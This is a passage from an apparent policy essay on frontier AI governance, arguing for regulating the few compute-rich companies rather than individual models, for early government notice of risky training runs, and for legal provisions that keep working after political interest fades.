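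Falling training costs are a serious problem for fixed compute thresholds, as the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP showed, but less of a problem for watching the frontier. Cheaper training lets more companies reach last year's level, but only about a dozen still have enough compute to stay ahead. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest regulating those companies as a whole instead of individual models. A regulator would then have to notice a company's spending, which is much harder to miss than the size of one training run.

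Early notice also improves resilience. A government that learns that a developer is training a model likely to be very good at hacking can start protecting hospitals and power stations before the model comes out, even without the power to stop the training run.

A more troubling objection is that the governments that most need these remedies are the least likely to adopt them. A ministry that does not want to know about training runs will not ask for a law requiring that it be told. But governments change their minds after accidents and scandals, and a law passed then can stay in force after interest fades. The Three Mile Island accident led the NRC to put resident inspectors at every operating plant, and they are still there. There was a series of public AI incidents in 2026, and Congress now has three serious bills before it. The provisions most worth passing are those that would keep working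 under a government that had lost interest, such as automatic reports from utilities, fees fixed by law, and a state regulator with its own right to see the records.
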